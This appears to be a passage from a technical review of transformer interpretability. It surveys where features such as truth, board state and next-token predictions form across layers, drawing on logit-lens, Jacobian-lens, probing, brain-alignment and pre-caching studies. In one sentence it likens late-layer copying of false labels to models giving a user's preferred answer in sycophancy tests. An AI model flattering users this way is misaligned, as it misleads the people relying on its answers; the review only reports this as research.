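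$$c = \min\{\,l : \text{JSD}(p_L, p_l) \le 0.5\,\}$$

They called a token "deep-thinking" if it settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.

In one response plotted layer by layer, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" and the symbols of the answer settled late. The answer "13" settled late when it first appeared but earlier when the model repeated it, presumably because copying a number takes less work than computing it.

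Chen and colleagues then checked whether answers with more late-settling tokens were more often correct. Over eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for late settling, 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence, and −0.594 for answer length. The individual correlations for late settling ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. Each correlation used only five data points, because Chen and colleagues first sorted the answers into five groups.

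The definition of settling is also loose, because a token counts as settled at the first layer where its distribution comes close to the final one, even if it moves away again in the next layer. Because the method uses the plain logit lens, a token can seem to settle late when its prediction is already present and only the coordinates representing it change late. This is less of a problem for comparing tokens within one model than for estimating the depth at which a model's prediction forms.

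These results are consistent with the finding that models use no more depth on harder problems. Chen and colleagues measured how deep into the network the prediction for the current token keeps changing, and most of the changes that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half were changes to that prediction.

### When a middle layer has the better answer

Late layers can also make an answer worse. In 2023, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models prompts with worked examples, some of which had false labels, and used the logit lens to decode an answer at each layer. In the early layers, the models were about equally accurate with true and false labels. After a certain depth, the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with false labels kept falling. The researchers called this overthinking and traced part of it to attention heads in late layers that copy false labels from the examples.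 Removing these heads reduced the effect. Belrose and colleagues extended the analysis to more models the same year.

A middle layer's answer is better here only in the sense that it is more truthful. A list of false labels is likely to continue with another false one, so training a model to predict text favors that continuation. Late layers that produce it improve the prediction but make the answer less truthful, much as models gave their user's preferred answer in the tests of sycophancy. Stopping early would not help in general, because each further layer tends to improve the prediction on ordinary text.

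In large recent models, a middle layer can also hold an answer that the model isn't about to give at all. Gurnee and colleagues found examples in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer they computed

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

which is the average effect of a small change in the state at position $t$ on the final states at that position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Applying $J_l$ and then the unembedding to a state gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Unlike the tuned lens, this method relies on cause and effect inside the model, not on a match with the output.

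In one test, the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

### Where the output takes over

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. In roughly the first 38% of layers, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about 92%, it gives words for what the model is working on, which often stay the same across neighbouring tokens. After that, the words change from token to token and mostly match what the model outputs next. They call the middle band a workspace, after a theory from neuroscience about how the brain shares information.

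The last band in Sonnet 4.5 is much shorter than the stretch of layers that refines predictions in Llama 3.1 70B, which begins around the middle of the model. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the two methods also measure different things. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's agreement with the next token rises slowly through the middle band, then jumps near the end. A model could therefore begin refining its prediction halfway through its layers while words for other content remain readable for many more layers.

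Only some tasks depend heavily on content in the middle band. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions that need two silent reasoning steps fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and most predictions on ordinary text were nearly unaffected. The content that the lens picks out accounts for less than 10% of the variance of the states, so the three bands don't describe everything the model represents. A feature such as grammatical number could follow a different curve.

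The early boundary might appear only because the lens fails to read what the first third of the model holds, so Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other, which suggests that the model selects one interpretation around that depth.

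The late boundary has less independent support. After the last layer, there is no more attention to carry information to later positions, so the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens and can give only the next token. The method therefore always produces some shift towards the output, but it doesn't determine where that shift begins. The model also hasn't necessarily erased "seven" when it drops from the top of the list, and a linear probe trained on the last layer might still find it.

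## Comparing layers across many tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns one feature at a time. If late layers lose general information about a text as they produce the next token, they should also lose information about other properties, such as the text's topic or tone. Researchers have tested this by scoring every layer of a model on dozens of tasks.

### Scores on 32 tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used 32 English tasks from a public benchmark for text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that stands for a whole text. Ten of the tasks involve classifying texts, such as identifying what a bank customer wants. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six grouping texts by subject, four ranking candidate texts by relevance, and three deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. For each task, the researchers took the embedding from every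 layer.

The comparison covered models with different designs and training. Pythia and Llama 3 are autoregressive transformers, trained in the usual way to predict the next token. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. BERT fills in masked words, using attention that runs in both directions.

In nearly every task, some earlier layer outperformed the last one. Averaged over tasks, the best layer outperformed the last by 2 to 16%, and it was often near the middle of the network. This held for all three designs.

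This comparison favours the earlier layers, because it compares the best of many earlier layers with only the last layer. Even if all layers were equally good, noise would usually make at least one earlier layer score higher than the last. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, therefore treat such gains as upper bounds. They also tested a fixed depth, 60% of the way up the model. They used nine recent language models and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest model in each family.

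| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Rescaled copy, 60% depth | Best location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Averaged over all nine models, moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised accuracy by only about half a point, and in the smallest Llama the last layer did better. Reading the rescaled copy of the state that the MLP at that depth receives gave a larger gain, 2.4 points on average. Odonnat and colleagues chose both the depth and the copy after looking at the results, so these gains are slightly overstated.

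The rescaling adds no information about the text. It adjusts each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, yet it improved the scores about four times as much as the change of depth did. The rescaled copy comes from just before the MLP rather than just after it, which may explain a little of the improvement. Each classifier learned from only 8 to 16 examples per label, with a penalty on large weights, so its accuracy depends on the relative sizes of the coordinates as well as on what they represent. This could also explain some of the difference between layers.

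### Entropy, curvature and robustness

To explain why some layers do better, Skean and colleagues measured three properties of each layer that don't depend on any task. Entropy describes how many directions the vectors spread over. Put the vectors of a text's tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. With $p_i$ for each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy is

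$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

and $e^S$ is roughly the number of directions in use. Four token vectors of equal length at right angles give $e^S = 4$. Four vectors that all point the same way give 1.

A single long vector can also lower the entropy. If one of the four perpendicular vectors has a squared length of 97 and the others have 1, $e^S$ is about 1.2, even though the other three are as different from one another as before. Low entropy therefore doesn't always mean a layer has discarded information.

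Curvature describes the path from one token's vector to the next. If $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ is the step from token $k$ to token $k+1$, the curvature is the average angle between successive steps:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

for a text of $L$ tokens. A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a path that turns a right angle at every token has a curvature of 90 degrees.

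Three scores, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, measure robustness using two damaged copies of each text, made by splitting words and introducing typing errors. Each score measures in a different way whether a layer gives the two copies similar representations that are distinct from those of other texts.

In Pythia-410M, DiME had the strongest association with task performance across layers, and curvature and InfoNCE were also strong. In BERT, LiDAR and the entropy of whole-text averages had the strongest associations, so no one measure predicts the best layer in both models. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because each association comes from the layers of a single model, and neighbouring layers are similar. Almost any measure that peaks or dips in the middle layers would correlate with scores that peak there.

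Some of these associations fit poorly with the paper's explanation that middle layers keep useful information and discard noise. In Pythia-410M, task scores were higher at layers with lower entropy and straighter paths, as the explanation requires. But they were also higher where DiME was lower and InfoNCE was higher, and LiDAR was lowest in the middle layers. By the paper's definitions, all three results mean that the better layers were less robust to typing errors. Unless the plots reverse a sign, robustness doesn't explain why the middle layers do well.

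Entropy doesn't explain the middle layers' advantage in general either. Pythia's entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, especially in larger Pythia models, but BERT's stays high throughout and Mamba's changes little with depth. All three do best before the last layer, so a model can have the advantage without the drop.

### Intrinsic dimension and the brain

Entropy counts straight directions, which can overstate how freely a set of points varies. Each point on a coiled wire has three coordinates, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate it, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

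One can estimate this number by counting neighbours. Over short distances, doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a wire, multiplies it by four on a sheet and by eight in a solid. In general, the count grows as

$$n(r) \propto r^{d}$$

where $r$ is the radius and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. For a layer of a language model, the points are the states that many different texts produce.

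Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token states from 10,000 random passages of 20 words each. In six OPT and Pythia models, the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Probes for sentence meaning were most accurate near the peak, while probes for surface properties became less accurate with depth.

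Pythia's middle layers therefore have both low entropy and high dimension, so they can be described as compressed or rich, depending on the measure. These results are compatible because Skean and colleagues measured how the tokens within one text spread out, while Cheng and colleagues measured how the last token's state varies between texts. A few very long vectors can also lower the entropy without reducing the number of ways in which states vary locally.

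Cheng and colleagues then compared the layers with recordings of the human brain. Three people had listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow, and nine others had heard a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains. For each layer, the team fitted a linear map from the model's states to the recorded responses and tested its predictions on held-out data.

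The best layers for predicting brain activity lay between 40% and 70% of the way up the language models. They were usually within one layer of the peak in dimension, and the largest gap was 5 layers, in a 40-layer model. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the dimension and the fMRI predictions both peaked at layer 13, and the electrode predictions peaked at layer 12. The peaks in dimension and in brain prediction both formed during training, so the architecture alone does not explain them.

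A layer's dimension explained its match with the brain better than its accuracy at predicting the next token did. Predictions decoded with the tuned lens always improved from one layer to the next, but the match with the brain peaked before the last layer. Across the language models, the fMRI match had a rank correlation of 0.88 with dimension and −0.63 with prediction error.

High dimension alone does not cause the match. The team built random features of the same stimuli with dimensions at least as high as those of the models' layers, but these predicted brain activity poorly, with a correlation of about 0.04, compared with over 0.1 for the best layers. A small speech model was an exception to the main pattern, because dimension didn't predict its best layer. Its match with fMRI seemed to come from low-level properties of sound.

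Other brain studies mostly support the same conclusion. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies and concludes that they support an advantage for middle layers. The 25 studies are not independent tests of that advantage, because they address many different questions and one of them shares two authors with the 2026 brain study. The review also includes a dissenting result from Lin and colleagues, who found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrinks or reverses once they control for the number of coordinates in the states. This is a serious problem for comparisons between models, but not between layers of one model, because the residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer.

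### Do the two kinds of layer drift apart?

Cheng and colleagues also claim that the most predictive layers and the most descriptive ones get further apart as models get better at prediction. If so, better models would have features such as truth further from the output. They make this claim in their discussion and don't test it directly in their main experiments.

The most predictive layer was the last one in every language model, so its distance from the peak in dimension can grow only if the peak moves to a smaller fraction of the depth. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak moved during training before settling at layer 13. But to show a drift, the peak would have to move consistently away from the output as prediction improves, in several models. In the table above, the best layers for recent and much stronger models are at about 50% of the depth for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 and 70% for Qwen3. This is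 no earlier than the 40 to 70% that Cheng and colleagues found in older models. The evidence is weak because the tasks differ, but it doesn't support a general drift.

The evidence better supports a more modest version of the claim, that a model can get better at prediction without getting better at general description, whether or not training changes which layers do best at each. One study in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words matches the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved prediction but not the match.

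### Compression in image networks

Research on image classifiers suggests another reason for the decline in late layers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last layers of a trained classifier map all images of one class to nearly the same point. If a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs gives every cat almost the same state, it classifies them very well, but a probe can no longer detect whether a cat is black or white.

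Masarczyk and colleagues extended this in 2023 by describing the tunnel effect. The earlier layers make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, the tunnel, compress a representation that was already good enough. This compression doesn't hurt performance on the original task, but it makes the network worse on other kinds of data. On this account, late layers lose information because the training task doesn't need it, and this can happen even in networks that don't predict tokens or process language.

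Skean and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they probed five image models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose towards the last layers. Only AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece as a language model predicts text, was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the middle-layer advantage to autoregressive training, although BERT, which is not trained that way, also shows it in their results.

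The choice of test images may explain much of this disagreement. Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 image models on 18 datasets, some of them far from ordinary photographs. For the version of DINOv2 with 307 million parameters, the best location beat the last layer's residual stream by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and by 8.4 points on Quickdraw (rough sketches). Across datasets, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with difficulty, which they defined as the last layer's error. Part of this correlation follows from that definition, because a model that already scores 99% on CIFAR-10 can gain at most one point.

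Their test with damaged images partly avoids this problem. They trained classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with blur, snow, noise or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. As the damage increased, the best-performing layer shifted earlier in the network. The tunnel effect would produce this pattern, but so would errors that accumulated as each layer processed the distorted output of the one before.

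A smaller experiment gives better evidence about why accuracy declines in late layers. Odonnat and colleagues probed a 12-layer ViT before and after training it further on the test dataset. Before the extra training, middle layers did best on images with heavy noise or altered contrast. Afterwards, accuracy kept rising through the last layer. The architecture had not changed, so the late decline depended on how well the model's training matched the probe's task.

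Odonnat and colleagues show the effect of unfamiliar data only for image models. A language model also has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, rather than just cats from dogs, so more of the differences between texts are useful for its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the most similar prompts had distinct states at the last layer, so the states did not collapse completely. Partial compression is still possible, and would appear as the loss of particular features that aren't needed to predict the next token.

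### Averages over tasks and tokens

An average over tasks can peak at a layer where no single task does. Suppose one property scores 80, 75 and 40 at an early, a middle and a late layer, and another scores 40, 75 and 80. The averages are 60, 75 and 60, so the middle layer has the highest average even though one property is most readable at the early layer and the other at the late layer. A high average score across 32 tasks therefore makes a layer a good source of general-purpose embeddings, but it doesn't show that truth or any other feature peaks there.

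It is even weaker evidence about where a feature begins. The first property in the example was readable before the middle layer and may have begun even earlier. Locating a feature's onset requires a curve for that feature, because the onset can shift considerably within one model, as it did with the harder truth tasks.

Odonnat and colleagues represented each text as the average of the states of all its ordinary tokens. This could favour middle layers even if the last token's state in a late layer still held everything the task needs. In a language model, a late layer's states mostly serve to predict the next word at each position, so their average mixes many local predictions. A middle layer's states may share more of the text's general content, which averaging preserves better.

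Averaging can also hide a feature. If a truth feature has a size of 3 at the last token of a ten-token statement and is absent from the other nine, its size in the average is 0.3. The truth and board probes read a single position, so their curves don't have this problem.

The choice of token can't explain the whole pattern. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token and still found the best match with the brain between 40 and 70% of the depth. Odonnat and colleagues used averages and found their best locations between 50 and 70%, which largely overlaps with that range. A direct test would use both the last token and averages at every layer on the same tasks.

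Truth fits the general pattern fairly well, since Ying and colleagues chose a layer about 41% of the way up Llama-3.3-70B for their truth probes. Probes for board state peak later, and probes for chess players' skill peak at the last layer. OthelloGPT's probes use the same kind of games as its training, so we would expect a late peak based on the image results for familiar data. But working out the board may simply take most of the model's layers.

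## How next-token training rewards features for later use

The order of the computation and the way training adjusts the weights help explain why a model trained only to predict the next token computes the whole board, and why it finishes before the last layer. The number of layers needed to compute the board doesn't explain either.

### The argument from order

A layer can read only what earlier layers have written, so a feature must exist before any step that uses it. If that step and everything after it occupy the last $m$ of a model's $L$ layers, the feature must be present by layer $L - m$. OthelloGPT fits this well, since the board state becomes decodable with high accuracy just before the layers that apply the rules.

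The argument implies only that a feature must form before the model uses it. It doesn't determine how much earlier the feature forms or whether it stays readable after its last use.

The argument also covers only features that the later step uses as input, and a description of the task doesn't tell us which features those are. A person would work out the board before listing the legal moves, but late in a game OthelloGPT often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the first few moves of a game, the board and the legal moves sometimes become correct at the same layer, which they discuss under memorisation. A model that has memorised what can follow a short opening can continue it without computing the board. The argument therefore explains an early board representation only where the model derives its moves from the board.

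On any turn in Othello, many discs don't affect which moves are legal, so the model doesn't need them for its current prediction. Probes can still read those discs from the model's activations.

### Three sources of training signal

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies how models learn features that seem useless for predicting the next token. Here, a feature is useless for a token if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it. The label applies to one position at a time, so the state of a disc may be useless now but determine whether a move is legal two turns later. The definition works well for games but is hard to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows what an optimal predictor of English computes.

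Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the total loss $L = \sum_j L_j$, where $L_j$ is the penalty for the prediction made at position $j$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Rofin and colleagues take the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $k$, written $x_i^k$, and separate the part of the gradient that passes through it from the part that doesn't.

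To do this they use a stop-gradient. They run the model as usual, so every prediction stays the same, but treat $x_i^k$ as a constant when they calculate the gradient. This removes every effect that a weight has on the loss by way of $x_i^k$. With $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the loss at position $j$ under this operation, the gradient has three parts:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

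$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

When we add the parts, the stopped terms cancel and leave the full gradient. Losses before position $i$ contribute nothing to the pre-cached part because no information flows backwards along the text.

Next-token training can produce a feature in three ways. In direct learning, the feature improves the prediction at its own position. In pre-caching, later positions read the feature through attention and use it for their own predictions. Circuit sharing covers all other cases, which arise mainly because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A circuit that training builds for the positions where it is useful therefore runs at all the other positions too.

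A model with one weight shows all three. Let positions 1 and 2 have inputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ and states $s_1 = \theta a_1$ and $s_2 = \theta a_2$, and let the prediction at position 2 read both states. Then

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = a_1\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial s_1} + a_1\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial s_1} + a_2\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial s_2}$$

For the state $s_1$, the terms from left to right are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. If $s_1$ does not affect the prediction at position 1, the direct term is zero, but the other two can still change $\theta$.

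Rofin and colleagues then measured how much each part contributed to a particular feature. Let $w$ be the direction of a linear probe fitted to the finished model, whose weights are $\theta^*$. During training, the feature's distance from its final value is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot x_i^k(\theta) - w\cdot x_i^k(\theta^*)\right)^2$$

and the influence of a gradient part $G$ is the inner product $\langle \nabla_\theta R,\, G\rangle$. It is positive when a training step along that part brings the feature closer to its final value. Since the probe directions exist only once training has finished, Rofin and colleagues trained each model twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and added up the influences during the second run. That is too expensive for a large model.

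### What the gradient implies about depth

These equations imply a rule about depth, though Rofin and colleagues don't derive it. The last layer's state at a position goes only to the unembedding at that position. No later position attends to it, so for $k = L$ the stop-gradient changes nothing in the later losses, and the pre-cached part is exactly zero. Later positions have $L - k$ layers in which to use a feature present at layer $k$. In an 8-layer model, that is three layers for a feature at layer 5, one for a feature at layer 7 and none for a feature at layer 8. Training therefore doesn't reward forming a feature at the last layer if only later predictions benefit from it, and the feature must form earlier still if later positions need several layers to use it.

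The same reasoning would apply to truth if true statements tend to occur together, so that the truth of one sentence helps predict later ones.

The rule is less informative about features that come from circuit sharing, which form at whatever depth suits the positions where they are useful. The shared part also isn't zero at the last layer. The division between the two parts depends on $k$. If a later position reads position $i$ in layer 3, that counts as pre-caching for the state after layer 2, but as sharing for the state after layer 3, because the later position has already read the information by then. Some of the fall in pre-cached influence with depth therefore comes from how the two parts are defined.

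Rofin and colleagues compared direct and pre-cached influence layer by layer only in a 4-layer language model, which they trained on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. For parts of speech and grammatical relations, direct influence was greater at every layer. For a token's position in the original story, which the model has to infer from the excerpt's content, pre-cached influence was greater at layers 2 and 3, while direct influence was greater at layer 1 and very slightly greater at layer 4. The result for story position fits the rule, but it covers only one feature in a tiny model, and pre-cached influence at layer 4 is zero by construction.

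*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) provides a different kind of evidence. One of its transformers learned a process called RRXOR, which produces two random bits and then their XOR. A belief state is what an observer who knows the process can infer about its hidden state from the sequence so far. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same prediction for the next bit. For example, the second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, but the first bit is still needed to predict the XOR that follows.

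A linear regression could not recover the arrangement of these belief states from the last layer's state, but it could from the states of all layers joined together, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the arrangement of next-token predictions. For another process, the last layer was enough. The first result is close to what the rule predicts, because predicting the next token doesn't require the distinctions missing from the last layer. But joining the states also gives the regression many more coordinates, and the result doesn't show which layers hold the missing distinctions.

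In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed the states of an 8-layer model trained on web text into discrete codes and measured the mutual information between them. The codes for the last layers shared the most information with the final-layer state that produces the next token, and also with the one that produces the token after that. This doesn't contradict the rule, because a good guess at the next word is informative about the word after it. The last layer can therefore predict later states without holding information useful only for those states. States from the same layer may also resemble one another simply because they share a format.

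### Two tasks with known circuits

Rofin and colleagues checked the decomposition on two tasks whose solutions they understood. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the next ten repeat the most frequent one (or one of the most frequent, if there is a tie). The feature of interest is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half, and the feature is whether the preceding token is "A". The first half is random in both tasks, so neither feature helps to predict it.

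Two-layer models were trained with and without two restrictions, myopic training and untied training. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which removes pre-caching. Attention reads earlier positions as usual, but the loss at one position sends no gradient back into the states of earlier ones. Untied training limits circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first half of the sequence and another for the second. Positions in the second half still attend to states from the first.

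In the first half, probes read both features least reliably when both restrictions applied, and removing either restriction made the probes more reliable. The table gives each model's accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
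| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic models fail at Conditioned Majority because the task takes two attention steps. The first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A", and the second has to collect the marked tokens. Marking a token never improves the prediction at that token's own position, in either half of the sequence, so the model can only begin learning to do it through pre-caching. In Majority, predicting the second half directly requires finding the most frequent token. The model learns the feature there and, because positions share weights, also computes it in the first half.

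The influence measurements mostly agree with this account. In Majority, sharing was the main source of the feature until the tenth token, when the feature becomes useful. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching was the main source in the untied model. The normal model showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that it learned a less robust shortcut.

### Why OthelloGPT tracks discs it doesn't need

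Rofin and colleagues then trained a 6-layer Othello model on 5.12 million random games. They counted a disc as useful if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. They excluded empty squares and measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Source | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
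| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly supports only the useful discs. Useless discs still get a positive signal from pre-caching and circuit sharing, which explains why probes can read them. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, their total signal is about half that of the useful discs, and most of it comes from circuit sharing (6.4) rather than pre-caching (1.8). The model therefore seems to represent a disc that doesn't matter now mainly because the same weights track discs that do matter elsewhere.

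These intervals come from a single training run, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between runs. The influences were also noisy across positions. Pre-caching seemed to become more important relative to direct learning later in the game, but Rofin and colleagues want more experiments before concluding that it does.

They also trained a myopic Othello model, and the board was much harder to read from it than from the normal model. But the myopic model's training was unstable and it never predicted moves as well, so poor training in general could explain the difference.

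Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 and 2025 that the board representation in OthelloGPT is fragile, especially for boards that share the same set of legal moves. The difference between useful and useless discs helps to explain this weakness. The correct prediction is the same for two such boards, so direct learning does not train the model to distinguish them, and only the other two sources do. In the model that Rofin and colleagues trained, probes read useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, as should happen if this account is correct.

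The account applies most clearly to boards that differ in a single disc. Two boards can also differ in several discs and still have the same legal moves, even though changing any one of those discs alone would change the legal moves. Direct learning does support features for those discs. The account also doesn't cover models that treat the same board differently after different openings, because both the discs and the legal moves are then identical.

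The advantage of useful discs over useless ones grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues think this is most likely because direct learning matters more in the deepest layers. That would follow from the rule about depth, since the deeper a state is, the fewer layers later positions have in which to use it. But the intervals in the table aren't split by layer, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

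A state can help later predictions even if pre-caching played no part in forming it. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis: the features that best predict the next token are also the ones most useful at later positions. Under pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will help later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. To distinguish the two explanations, they compared the loss of a normal model with that of a myopic one. They call the difference the myopia gap, and it should be small if breadcrumbs are enough.

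They first built a task that makes pre-caching worthwhile. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is not useful at position $n$ but may be useful at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute it in layer 1 at each position, so layer 2 only has to add up ten precomputed values. Without this pre-caching, layer 2 would have to compute ten sines at once.

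Normal models learned the efficient method. A linear probe could read $\sin(10\,x_n)$ after layer 1. With $p = 0.3$, the models' loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never used, their loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10.

The probe could still read $\sin(10\,x_n)$ after layer 2, where no later position can use it. Wu and colleagues describe it as left over from the earlier layer, and the final readout doesn't use it. The rule about depth explains why such a feature must form before the last layer, but it doesn't imply that the feature then disappears.

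In ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 64-token sequences.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Earlier text lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Features computed to predict the current token are therefore nearly enough for predicting later ones here. Preparing for later tokens also worsens the current prediction very little. Wu and colleagues trained a new model that could attend to the finished normal model's states, so it did not need to prepare any itself, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

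In Pythia models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started these runs from normally trained models, so the myopic versions first had to unlearn any pre-caching. Part of the larger gap could reflect how much each model had to unlearn or how quickly it adapted. In Pythia-410M, the gradient from the immediate prediction stayed larger than the gradient from later predictions throughout the original training.

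The gap between normal and myopic models depends on the task as much as on model size. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so a normal model can use those positions for other computation. With padding to ten digits, the normal model multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The myopic model was correct 39% of the time with no extra padding and 5% with padding to ten digits.

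Rofin and colleagues' 4-layer story model is smaller than GPT-2 but had a far larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 under normal training and 3.29 under myopic training. A difference between the two versions of myopic training may explain this. Wu and colleagues let the current loss train the weights that attention uses to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after those weights have acted, so the loss can train them only through a position's attention to itself. This harsher restriction may remove ordinary learning about how to read context as well as pre-caching. Even so, parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as readable in the myopic story models as in the normal ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to depend on pre-caching.

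### Pre-cached features in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice isn't practical, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, removed one feature at one position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the predicted distribution for each later token $j$. For each feature they computed

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

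A high $Q$ means that the feature matters mainly for tokens after the next one. The approximation describes the gradient only near the end of training. It also leaves out circuit sharing, because removing a feature affects only what passes through that state.

Among the 14,565 features kept, those with extreme values of $Q$ mostly concerned code or the formal structure of the text. A feature for class and method definitions had the highest value, about 13,700, and one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had the lowest, 0.002. The very high values arise partly because the denominator of $Q$ is close to zero. On a log scale, $Q$ varied more among formal features (standard deviation 1.63) than among the rest (1.23). Steering towards features with high $Q$ made the model write more code and punctuation.

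Some code features are pre-cached, which makes sense because an opening bracket or a class definition constrains text that may come much later. Others lie at the opposite end of the range, so being about code doesn't make a feature pre-cached.

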